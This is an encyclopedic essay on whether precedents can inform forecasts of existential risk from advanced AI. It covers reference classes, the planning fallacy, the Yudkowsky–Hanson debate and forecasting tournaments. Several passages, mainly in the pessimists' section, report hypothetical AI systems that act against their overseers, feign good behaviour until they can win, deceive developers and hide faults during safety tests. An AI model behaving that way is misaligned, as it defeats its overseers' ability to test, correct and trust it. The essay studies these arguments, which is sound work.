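# The objection that advanced AI is too novel for any precedent to apply

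## What the objection says

The radical novelty objection holds that advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking, differs so much from everything before it that no precedent is evidence about how it will turn out. A precedent here is a past case, or a set of them, offered as such evidence. The objection is a reply to arguments from precedent in a long dispute over whether advanced AI carries an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers believe it does, while others believe the warnings have little basis. Both sides argue from precedents because nobody has observed the outcome in dispute.

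Both people who worry about advanced AI and people who are skeptical of the danger raise this objection. A skeptic might say that people have invented many things, that many of them caused alarm, and that none has ever killed everyone. A worried listener answers that AI is different. Or the worried person might argue that more capable species have displaced less capable ones, so humans should expect trouble from machines more capable than themselves. Then the skeptic answers that AI is different. In neither exchange does anyone explain what the difference is or why it matters to the conclusion.

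Comparisons like these are common in the debate. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a literature review of metaphors in AI policy, collects 55 analogies, including electricity, fire, nuclear weapons and humanity's evolutionary successor. The review treats analogies as more or less suitable for a purpose, and suggests that an analogy probably can't be flatly wrong. That seems fair for choosing a regulatory model, but it's too lenient for forecasting, because a prediction based on a bad comparison can be wrong.

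### The form of an argument from precedent

Stripped down, an argument from precedent runs like this:

1. Certain past cases had feature F.
2. Those cases had outcome O.
3. Advanced AI has feature F.
4. So expect outcome O from advanced AI.

In the skeptic's argument, F is being a human invention and O is that humanity survives. In the worried person's argument, F is being more capable than the currently dominant species, and O is that the less capable species loses its dominance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the general pattern, in which accepted similarities between two systems support the conclusion that they share a further one. This support varies in strength and is usually not certain. Pointing to a difference therefore doesn't refute the argument by itself, since every past case differs from the new one in some way.

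Analogies can also suggest ideas worth investigating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this more modest role from that of justifying a conclusion, though it notes that the distinction is not entirely clean. The radical novelty objection is about justification. Someone who accepts it can still use the history of nuclear weapons to come up with hypotheses about AI, but cannot count that history as evidence for any of them.

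The four-line form alone allows far too many arguments. Ploughs, aspirin and the telephone all have short names in English, and none of them has killed everyone. AI has a short name too. These premises are true, but they don't support the conclusion, because the length of a name has nothing to do with whether a thing is deadly. The argument works only if F has some connection with O, and much of the dispute over AI is about whether the features people cite have one.

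Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science who wrote on models and analogies in the 1960s, divided an analogy between two systems into three parts. The positive analogy is their known similarities, the negative analogy is their known differences, and the neutral analogy is the features nobody has yet been able to compare. A forecast about AI always concerns the neutral analogy, because nobody knows whether AI will share the precedent's outcome. Someone arguing from precedent uses the positive analogy to support a guess about that outcome. The objector answers with a disanalogy, a difference that supposedly weakens the comparison.

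People design AI, companies sell it and governments can regulate it, as with the earlier inventions the skeptic cites. A known difference is that an AI system, unlike a plough, can carry out a long series of actions without a person directing each one. It is not yet known whether engineers will be able to correct faults in very advanced systems after release, as they did with boilers and aircraft, so that question belongs to the neutral analogy. In the species comparison, the known similarity is an advantage in general problem-solving. A known difference is that natural selection shaped the species, while companies train the AI. It remains open whether that difference would keep advanced AI from competing with people for anything they need.

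In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Niels Bohr's model of the atom had early success with hydrogen, but its neutral analogies turned out to be negative for atoms with more than one electron. A critic who had said beforehand that other atoms differ from hydrogen would have been right, but would not have helped physicists find out which of the model's predictions would fail.

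### Reference classes and the planning experiments

When the precedent is a set of past cases, people can count how often an outcome occurred and use that frequency to estimate its probability in a new case. Such a set is called a reference class. Forecasters who estimate this way take the outside view, while those who work from the details and causes of the case at hand take the inside view. The distinction goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who in 1979 also named the planning fallacy, which is confidence that a project will go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects ran late.

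Experiments on that fallacy are the usual evidence that the outside view does better. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in the honours thesis they were finishing. The 33 who finished before the records stopped had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Only 29.7% of the students met their own best estimate. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had given on the assumption that everything went as badly as it could. In another study in the paper, students thought aloud while predicting when they would complete an assignment. About 74% of their thoughts were about how the work ahead would go, and 7% were about past experience with similar work.

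A Christmas shopping experiment supports the same conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that AI could end humanity, summarises it in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). Shoppers who described where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so detailed planning made people more optimistic without making them any quicker.

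*Planning Fallacy*, another essay by Yudkowsky, recommends doing little more than asking how long earlier projects took when a new task is broadly similar to them. The psychologists' own results are more complicated than this advice suggests. In their fourth study, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. A control group only predicted when they would finish. A second group recalled past assignments before predicting. A third group recalled them and then also had to work out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habits, and describe how that might happen.

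| Group | Average optimism, in days | Average size of error, in days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.3 | 1.8 | 29.3% |
| Recalled past assignments | 1.0 | 2.0 | 38.1% |
| Recalled them and linked them to this task | 0.1 | 1.9 | 60.0% |

Remembering the past alone did little. When the students linked it to the present task, their optimism disappeared, but the typical error stayed the same size because their guesses were now too late about as often as they were too early.

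These students said they usually finished about 1.3 days before a deadline, but those given a week finished in 4.3 days on average and those given two weeks in 9.1. A forecast based only on that habit would have been about two and a half days too late on average, a larger error than the control group's optimistic predictions. The students were right that this time would be different, but they overestimated how different. Observers asked to predict the students' finishing times relied more on past performance and tended to predict too late.

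Students who finished late blamed causes that they rated as more temporary and more specific to the occasion than the causes students gave for finishing on time. Buehler and colleagues interpret this as a way for people to discount an unwelcome record, for example by reasoning that the in-laws were visiting that weekend but are away this weekend. "AI is different" could be the same type of excuse, or it could be true. The experiments can't settle which, because they concern students and their coursework.

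Yudkowsky argues that asking when a student finished the last assignment works because predicting the next one is like "drawing another ball, at random, from the same barrel". The past assignments resemble the next one as closely as they resemble each other, and much the same forces are at work each time. He was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had drawn lessons for AI from the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Those four cases differ greatly from each other and from AI, and no experiment has shown that forecasters do better by relying only on such a record and ignoring everything else they know.

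Hanson objected, in a comment under the essay, that he had never meant the growth record to end the argument, and that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. Both men seem to have a point. The planning experiments don't justify excluding arguments about how AI works. Hanson's four cases may still count as evidence, but how much weight they deserve has to be argued for. Without that argument, the dispute tends to become what Yudkowsky calls reference class tennis, in which each side answers one reference class with another and neither can show that its own is the right one.

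### What "unprecedented" can mean

People who call AI unprecedented may be making any of three claims, and it's easy to slide from one to another in conversation.

**This outcome has never happened.** No invention has wiped out humanity, but none has ended disease and poverty either, so the claim applies to the hopes for AI as well as the fears. It doesn't change the evidence from precedents. In 1969 the mayor of Montreal promised that the stadium for the 1976 Olympics would have the first retractable stadium roof. No such roof had ever been late, because none had been built. But large construction projects often run late, so there was still reason to expect a delay, and the roof was not installed until 1989.

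**The objection may mean that no past case is a close match for advanced AI.** The honours thesis had the same problem to a lesser degree. Buehler and colleagues note that it was larger than the students' other projects and had no external deadline. In a separate classroom survey, students reported finishing 68% of their earlier projects later than they had expected. Of the thesis writers, 70% missed their best estimate. The groups were different and the similarity may be partly luck, but ordinary coursework was clearly some guide to the thesis. AI differs from its precedents much more than a thesis differs from an essay, which is a reason to give those precedents less weight but not to ignore them.

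**No past case is any evidence.** Let H be a statement about how advanced AI turns out, such as "its makers keep control of it", and let E be the record of some past case. E is evidence about H when learning E should change the probability of H, that is, when P(H | E) differs from P(H). The strong claim here is that the two are equal for every past case. A critic who calls the printing press a poor guide to AI has said only that the two probabilities are close, and would need a further argument to show that they are equal.

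The radical novelty objection is the claim that no past case is any evidence. The other two claims don't entail it, as the stadium roof and the thesis show. Someone could try to derive it from the lack of a close match by adding a premise, such as that a past case is evidence only if it is similar enough. They would then have to say how to measure similarity and how much is enough, and Buehler and colleagues found the notion of a "similar" experience elusive even for homework.

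### Total and local novelty

The objection also has a broad and a narrow version. The broad one, the total novelty claim, is that no past case bears on any question about advanced AI. Taken literally, it means that nobody could learn anything about advanced AI from the behaviour of earlier AI systems, from how firms behave in a race for a market, or from how governments respond to accidents. Probably few of the people who say "AI is different" mean to reject all of that evidence.

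The local novelty claim is only that a named feature of AI invalidates a named inference from a named precedent. For example, engineers made boilers safer by studying the ones that burst, and one might infer that they'll make AI safer in the same way, by finding faults and fixing them. An objector could reply that a sufficiently capable AI system might hide its faults from inspectors, which a boiler can't do. That reply may be wrong about AI, but people can look for evidence of concealment and debate it. It also doesn't challenge other lessons from boilers, such as how long legislatures took to require inspections.

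In the two exchanges about inventions and species, "AI is different" could mean either the total claim or the local one. If the worried listener means the total claim, it rules out the skeptic's record of harmless inventions, but it seems to rule out the displaced species as well. A skeptic who makes the total claim in the other exchange would also seem to lose both precedents. A local claim could in principle rule out only one record, provided someone can name a feature of AI that undermines the inference from that record but not from the other.

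## Risk pessimists: why reassuring precedents do not cover AI

People who warn about advanced AI are often told that past technologies turned out fine. A good reply has to explain when a safe record justifies confidence and show why AI does not meet those conditions. Yudkowsky attempted the first part in 2010, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Since then, he and others have said more about which features of AI make the record a poor guide.

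### Drawing from the same barrel

Yudkowsky was answering both Hanson and taw, a commenter on the forum Less Wrong. Taw had dismissed the intelligence explosion, the idea that AI could improve itself until it far exceeded human ability. Taw argued that people have often believed a new world was coming and have always been wrong. Hanson had made a forecast from his growth record and told readers to expect excuses for treating AI as an exception. Yudkowsky found that forecast interesting but didn't accept it. He objected mainly that both writers treated further argument as suspect.

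His comparison with drawing balls from a barrel belongs to a short argument:

1. The planning experiments justify ignoring other arguments only when the next case is another draw from the same barrel as many past ones.
2. AI that improves itself isn't such a draw. The proposed precedents are few and very different from each other, and AI is more different still.
3. So the experiments don't justify ignoring arguments about how such AI would work.

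To make step 1 explicit, Yudkowsky asks why anyone should accept a forecast based on the growth record and then stop gathering arguments. The only evidence for stopping is a list of students who expected to finish their homework ten days early and finished one day early, which has no obvious connection with AI.

He prefers to reason from causes and to make only weak, qualitative predictions. For example, he predicts that some AI will eventually improve itself very rapidly in one place, instead of the whole economy speeding up together. Because this prediction has no date or probability, it is less likely to be wrong than a student's promise to finish ten days early, but it is also less useful. A government deciding whether to restrict AI research would want to know whether "eventually" means in ten years or in three hundred.

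A weak point in step 2 is that ploughs, aspirin and telephones also differ greatly from each other, and none of them ended humanity. A vet who finds that a drug is harmless in mice, dogs and pigs has more reason to think it's harmless in horses than if she had tried it only on mice. In the same way, variety among past inventions could make their record more reassuring. To answer this, a pessimist has to name a way AI differs from all of them and explain why that difference matters to human survival.

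### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky's essay gives three reference classes for self-improving AI, each with a different forecast.

| Who proposed it | Reference class | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil | Nothing much will happen |
| Hanson | The arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry | The whole economy will start growing much faster |
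| Yudkowsky, for the sake of argument | The origin of life, and the arrival of human design alongside evolution | Anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too cautious |

Yudkowsky's reference class contains changes in the process that produces complicated, well-adapted things. Natural selection began with life, and there was hardly any deliberate design before humans. He doesn't claim that this class is the right one. If one AI suddenly outstrips everything else, he writes, people will say afterwards that it resembled the origin of life. If the economy accelerates, they'll say it resembled farming, and if nothing happens, they'll compare it to a biblical prophecy. Nobody can tell beforehand which similarity will matter.

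Commenters under the essay also disagreed about which reference class to use when predicting whether aliens would be peaceful. One used earlier examples of contact. Another asked why the obvious choice wasn't the trend towards more peaceful contact as technology improves. It would be just as easy to start from the fact that most stars don't seem to have been eaten. A commenter also suspected that people in such disputes look for a class that supports what they already believe, then present the result as an outside view.

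That doesn't make every class equally good. Taw's class consists of beliefs, while the other two consist of events. Failed prophecies are some evidence of how easily people come to expect a new world, but they provide little evidence about what software can do. They are relevant to AI forecasts only to the extent that people form those forecasts the way prophets did.

### Hanson on abstractions

Hanson replied in the comments that the real issue was which abstractions to use, meaning summaries that leave out detail, such as "economic growth" or "intelligence". He said that outside views tend to use abstractions based on surface features that people already know to be useful, while inside views rely on more internal abstractions and longer chains of inference. He had mainly questioned whether Yudkowsky's internal abstractions were appropriate.

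Yudkowsky answered that he didn't see how a discussion could continue once someone claimed that their abstractions were closer to the surface and their reference class was therefore better. He suggested listing the past events without their labels and asking how much we can learn from them about the future one. He thought the inference from agriculture to self-improving AI sounded weak when stated that way.

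Hanson then asked Yudkowsky to examine his own terms in the same way. He wanted Yudkowsky to explain what "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out and why it's reasonable to leave it out, to look at how well other people had done when they relied on those abstractions, and to consider alternatives.

"The AI improves itself" might mean that it makes its code run faster, designs better chips or discovers a new way to learn, and each of these could run into a different limit. Rapid improvement is plausible if intelligence is a single ability that helps a system acquire more of it, but if the word covers thousands of separate skills, progress in one may do little for the rest. People usually trust an abstraction because it worked in past cases, so someone who rejects every precedent would have trouble defending the causal argument too.

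### The inventor and the overseers

One difference pessimists cite is that AI may change who or what does the inventing. People invented the steam engine and then improved it, but their brains stayed much the same. If an AI system does the work of improving AI, each success could make the next inventor better. Past technology offers no precedent for this, because humans did all the inventing.

In 2008 Hanson argued that the idea is less new than it sounds, because tools have long helped people make better tools. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), which collects their exchange, he imagines a company that plans to improve a set of tools in secret until it can take over the world. The nearest real case he knew was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's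 team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks the team didn't become more productive because most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that the outcome depends on how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or structure. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over and Engelbart's team did not. The mouse did not change Engelbart's brain, but Hanson's explanation may still apply to AI. If progress depends on many people trying things and reporting what went wrong, a cleverer inventor will have a limited effect unless AI systems can also do the trying and reporting.

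Pessimists also argue that an AI system may act against the people who oversee it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early example in *Existential Risks* (2002), involving a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. It does this to solve the problem, not because it hates people.

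Yudkowsky develops the point in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of difficulties hosted by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Whatever a system's goal is, it can usually do more towards it with more resources and without interference. So a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal has a reason to look well behaved until it's nearly certain to win.

The list also contains a rough guess about timing. If deceiving the developers is an average problem in how early it appears as systems become more capable, then about half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after systems have begun to deceive. This figure comes from assuming ignorance about the order, not from a count. Deception would therefore matter more than most other faults, because it would make the later ones harder to find.

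### No second attempt

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom made a more general argument about every threat to humanity's survival. People learned to cope with epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents by living through many of them. Nobody would survive extinction to learn from it, so he concluded that people have to foresee such threats and act in advance. He also warned against relying on institutions and attitudes that developed in response to smaller disasters.

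AI was only one of the threats on Bostrom's list, and he thought it desirable to get superintelligence early because it could help people deal with the others. In his view, therefore, the lack of a second attempt did not settle whether to build the technology. That decision also depends on how likely the first attempt is to fail and on what people risk by waiting.

In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky applies the argument to alignment, the task of giving AI the goals its developers intend. He writes that developers must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system capable of killing everyone. According to MIRI's page, they can gather plenty of information from weaker systems beforehand. Yudkowsky also thinks people would find out what works if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. So he isn't claiming that alignment is impossible, and his argument would be much weaker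 if the worst failures were survivable.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, describe the problem as a gap between Before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone and developers can therefore test it, and After, when it is capable of killing everyone. The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, compares testing to making a co-worker the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he'd abuse real power over a country. The townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour proves little. Developers might try to convince a weaker AI that it really could take over, but then they would only have tested an AI that was easy enough to fool.

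The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about it from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects them to learn a lot. A commenter quotes his criticism under a later essay by Yudkowsky, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, points out that the book discusses reactor and spacecraft accidents but leaves out the reactors and spacecraft that worked. He adds that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a single threshold beyond which everything is lost.

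In a comment under *A non-review*, Yudkowsky replies to Barak that even with gradual progress, developers still have to apply lessons from failures they can observe to a situation where failure would kill them. His 2026 essay expands on this with the examples of lost space probes and the fall of France in 1940. People may recover from many small errors during a project and still get only one chance at the project as a whole.

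The essay answers anyone who thinks the argument needs AI to win in an instant. It's less convincing against Christiano, who accepts that there is a first critical try. As another commenter under the *Irretrievability* essay notes, the remaining disagreement is about how much of what developers learn will transfer, and the essay doesn't settle that. Suppose ten successive models, each more capable than the last, pass every safety test. If faults tend to appear gradually, these results are good evidence about the eleventh. If a system would misbehave only once it could win, the first ten would pass whether or not the eleventh is dangerous. So the dispute depends on which kind of fault is more likely, and on whether researchers can detect bad intentions before a system acts on them.

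### Two precedents, premise by premise

The features that pessimists name do different work against different precedents. The most common reassuring precedent is that no invention has ever caused human extinction. The case against relying on it is as follows:

1. The record is a reason to think AI is safe only if whatever made past inventions survivable will probably hold for AI too.
2. People survived past inventions because few could kill everyone, none had aims of its own that it pursued against its overseers, and someone was always left to repair the damage.
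3. Advanced AI may lack all three of these protections, and it may improve itself too quickly for people to add new ones.
4. So the record gives little reason to think AI is safe.

Bostrom's history supports part of premise 2. He thinks that, apart from asteroids and comets, there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century. If so, most past inventions, such as the plough, could not have killed everyone, so they don't count as tests of whether a technology that could do so will turn out harmless. The relevant record is short, and a short record without a catastrophe can't rule out quite a large danger. For example, if only three technologies have ever been capable of killing everyone, and each had a one in ten chance of doing so, all three would still turn out harmless about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729).

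Premise 3 is too weak to support a confident conclusion, because it is only the claim that AI may lack these protections. Someone who thinks AI will probably remain under control can still treat the record as relevant. Even if the argument succeeds, it only removes a reason to expect survival. Similarly, if a patient's blood sample turns out to have been contaminated, a reassuring result is worthless, but the patient is no more likely to be ill than before the test.

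Yudkowsky's later conclusions go well beyond this and beyond the weak predictions he recommended in 2010. In *AGI Ruin* he treats everyone's death as close to certain if developers use current techniques, a conclusion that depends on causal arguments about alignment. A Lawfare review of the 2025 book lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Setting aside the record of harmless inventions doesn't answer any of them.

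The other precedent is that engineers learn to make dangerous technologies safe by trial and error. Here the lack of a second attempt matters most:

1. Trial and error makes a technology safe only if people survive its failures, notice them and try again.
2. If an AI system is capable of killing everyone and has the wrong goals, people may not survive its failure.
3. People can learn from the failures of weaker systems, but this helps only if the lessons still hold for the more capable one.
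4. They may not hold, because the more capable system has new options and may hide its faults during tests.
5. So past success with trial and error gives little reason to expect the first such system to be safe.

The argument doesn't require alignment to be unusually difficult. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* uses the example of someone building an early steam vehicle who has seen only steam-powered pumps and simpler machines, and has never heard of brakes. Normally the machine would break, or at worst the driver would die, and someone would add brakes to the next one. But if leaving out brakes killed everyone, a fairly ordinary oversight would be enough to end the project.

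But premise 4 is again a claim about what may happen. As developers get better at using weaker systems to predict stronger ones, the argument gives less reason to reject the precedent.

### What survivors can observe

Citing humanity's survival would still be a problem even if AI were quite ordinary, because people can only examine a history that they survived. Bostrom points out that even if life dies out early on the vast majority of planets like Earth, any intelligent beings will find themselves on one of the exceptions, so they shouldn't conclude that life is hard to destroy. He was writing about the evolution of life on Earth, but the reasoning also applies to inventions.

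Suppose the inhabitants of 1,000 planets develop technology like ours. Either the technology is safe and all 1,000 populations survive, or it's risky and only 500 do. Both possibilities seem equally likely at first. A distant astronomer picks one planet in advance, waits, and finds its people alive. The chance of this was 100% if the technology is safe and 50% if it's risky. The probability that it's risky therefore falls from one half to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), which is one third.

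Someone who lives on one of the surviving planets will find that her species is still alive whether technology is safe or risky. If she takes it for granted that she exists and can check, her survival doesn't favour either possibility, and the probability of "risky" stays at one half. But she could also reason that twice as many planets have living people if technology is safe, so the fact that she is alive favours safety by two to one, which would bring the probability of "risky" back to one third.

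Which calculation is right depends on which observers she should count herself among. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that this problem had no solution yet. The record of survival may therefore provide as much evidence as it first appears to, less, or none. It would be a mistake to give it full weight without saying how one has dealt with the problem.

Lesser disasters are different, because they leave people behind to record them. Suppose that if technology is risky, 80% of the surviving planets have had an invention that killed at least a tenth of the population, and if it's safe, 20% have. Our inhabitant finds no such disaster in her planet's history. Her probability that technology is risky falls to 20% if she began at one half, and to about 11% if she began at one third. The evidence lowers her estimate in both cases, so a pessimist can't use the selection effect to dismiss the whole history of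 technology.

Bostrom makes a similar point about meteors, where smaller impacts help scientists estimate the chance of one large enough to destroy humanity. He adds that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. Near misses can still be informative. Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954, showed that even experts with a physical theory of their device could be wrong about its power by a factor of two and a half. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) reports that the designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed people, though the number is disputed, and gave more than a thousand others serious doses of radiation.

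AI developers could learn from a near miss in the same way, for instance if they caught a system deceiving them and worked out why. A long period without any such discovery would be harder to interpret, because the systems most capable of doing harm might also be the best at hiding it.

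## Skeptics: without a reference class there is no usable risk estimate

Some people who warn about advanced AI put a number on the danger, such as a 10% chance of human extinction within a few decades. A government that believed this number would have good reason to make AI one of its top priorities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on any such number, because nobody has a sound way of producing one. They are also known for the normal technology thesis, that AI will spread much as electricity did.

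Pessimists say AI differs too much from past inventions for the safe record of those inventions to be reassuring. The two skeptics use a similar argument to conclude that no one can calculate the probability of extinction from AI, because no past event is enough like it.

### Three ways to justify a number

They say a forecaster can try to convince a doubter by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking the doubter to trust her judgment.

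Car insurers use induction, estimating risk from the accidents of similar drivers. If two insurers choose different sets of drivers, their estimates might differ by 20%, which is good enough for the business. Narayanan and Kapoor write that extinction from AI has no reference class because it is "an event like no other", but they add that this is a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one, and past accidents are a fairly good guide to future accidents. Political events are harder to predict this way. When people wondered whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

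The two skeptics consider extinction from AI far more unusual than that. Others have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. The skeptics reply that we can learn nothing from any of these about whether someone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

This reply goes further than their own qualification allows. If uniqueness is a matter of degree, a distant precedent should still count as weak evidence. They also accept that past breakthroughs and catastrophes can offer qualitative insights. Overall, they seem to think that the past can't provide a risk estimate good enough for policy, which is a more modest claim than total novelty and easier to defend.

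People can deduce a probability without a record of the same event. A card player, for example, can work out the chance of drawing an ace without having seen anyone draw from that pack. In the skeptics' view, asteroid impacts are the exception among existential risks because theory and observation together give a usable estimate. Scientists can extrapolate from smaller impacts, as Bostrom noted, and can use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide.

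People can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity even though it has never happened, so the lack of an exact precedent can't be the only obstacle to estimating AI risk. AI lacks a well-tested theory connecting small failures to large ones. Some researchers have tried to calculate how much computing human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this approach much shakier than the asteroid model, and it doesn't address whether people would keep control of the AI.

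Only judgment is left, and they call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". With practice, someone can develop good judgment that she can't explain. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before the tests show it, because she has seen many patients and found out whether her hunches were right. Nobody has had that practice with human extinction.

### The 2022 tournament

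Their main evidence about judgment is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June through October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI, biological threats and nuclear weapons, or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. Because forecasters can't be rewarded after an extinction for having predicted it, the organisers tried out bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

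These were the estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.25% | Close to zero |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| 75th percentile | 12% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the highest of these figures is at least 100 times the lowest. They are comparing opposite ends of the two groups, and the medians differ only by a factor of about eight. That is still a big gap between people who had spent months trying to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

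Other signs suggest that the figures depend on who answers and how the question is worded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats, so part of each number may reflect a general outlook. Commenters there add that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also note that when the organisers surveyed the public, people who answered in odds instead of percentages gave estimates about a million times lower. An employee of the institute replies that this probably affected the tournament's participants less. That's plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter.

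A later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. With estimates this far apart, many of these people must be badly wrong, but we can't tell which ones from the disagreement alone.

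### Two forecasters and a trillion events

Perhaps track records could settle whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor think not, because the usual ways of scoring forecasts hardly penalise someone for overestimating rare risks. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. They imagine two forecasters, F and G:

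1. F and G forecast two different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both of them somehow know every true probability.
2. F always reports the truth. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% to an event whose real chance is one in a million.
3. Only about one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so G's rule rarely makes any difference. When it does, she is off by at most one percentage point.
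4. Averaged over all events, her habit costs her about 0.000025 on the logarithmic score and 0.0000003 on the Brier score.
5. Luck affects the scores far more than this, so F needs a huge number of forecasts before she can expect to come out ahead.

The number of events needed depends on G's lowest forecast, ε. Her average loss is on the order of ε² for the logarithmic score and ε³ for the Brier score, while the effect of luck on an average of N scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. N therefore has to be on the order of 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. If ε is 0.01, F would need about a hundred million events under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of beating G.

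These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, a surprise would hurt both of them and most of the luck would cancel out. With the other assumptions unchanged, about 100,000 shared events would be enough, and only the thousand or so with true probabilities below 1% would matter. For a simpler check, suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events. If she's right, the chance that none happens is only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so if none happened, that would be good evidence that she overestimates rare risks. So the two skeptics overstate their case when they call the error "simply empirically undetectable".

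Still, their conclusion about AI mostly holds. Nobody can test extinction forecasts by collecting 300 of them and counting how many come true, and skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over. They point out that if an excellent election forecaster announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, her record on elections would be no reason to believe her.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, and forecasters' accuracy on those had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risk. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Narayanan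 and Kapoor had written in 2024 that if anyone's estimates deserved trust, it was the superforecasters'. These results weaken that preference, but underestimating progress in mathematics doesn't mean the superforecasters were wrong about extinction.

### Hickman's defence of forecasting

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and previously for the Forecasting Research Institute, replied to the essay within weeks. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) argues that people make claims about unprecedented events anyway and that numbers make these claims clearer. One reader may take "negligible" to mean one in a million and another one in a hundred. Governments also have to divide money among asteroids, climate change and AI, even if they refuse to estimate the AI risk.

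In her example, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. The first sees only a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day. If it happened, he would raise his estimate to one in a thousand. The second already expects such an attack and would raise hers only to 10.2%. The numbers are supposed to show where the two disagree.

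The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, already gives one in 100,000, ten times his starting estimate. This mistake helps Hickman's case, since nobody could have caught it if the first person had only said "very unlikely". But it also shows how easily people can produce precise-looking numbers about rare events without much thought.

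She also gives a real example, a Metaculus question from December 2021 on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The site's combined forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast was more useful than the headlines from those weeks, when *Foreign Policy* reported that Moscow probably wouldn't attack and Al Jazeera published an article saying it would not.

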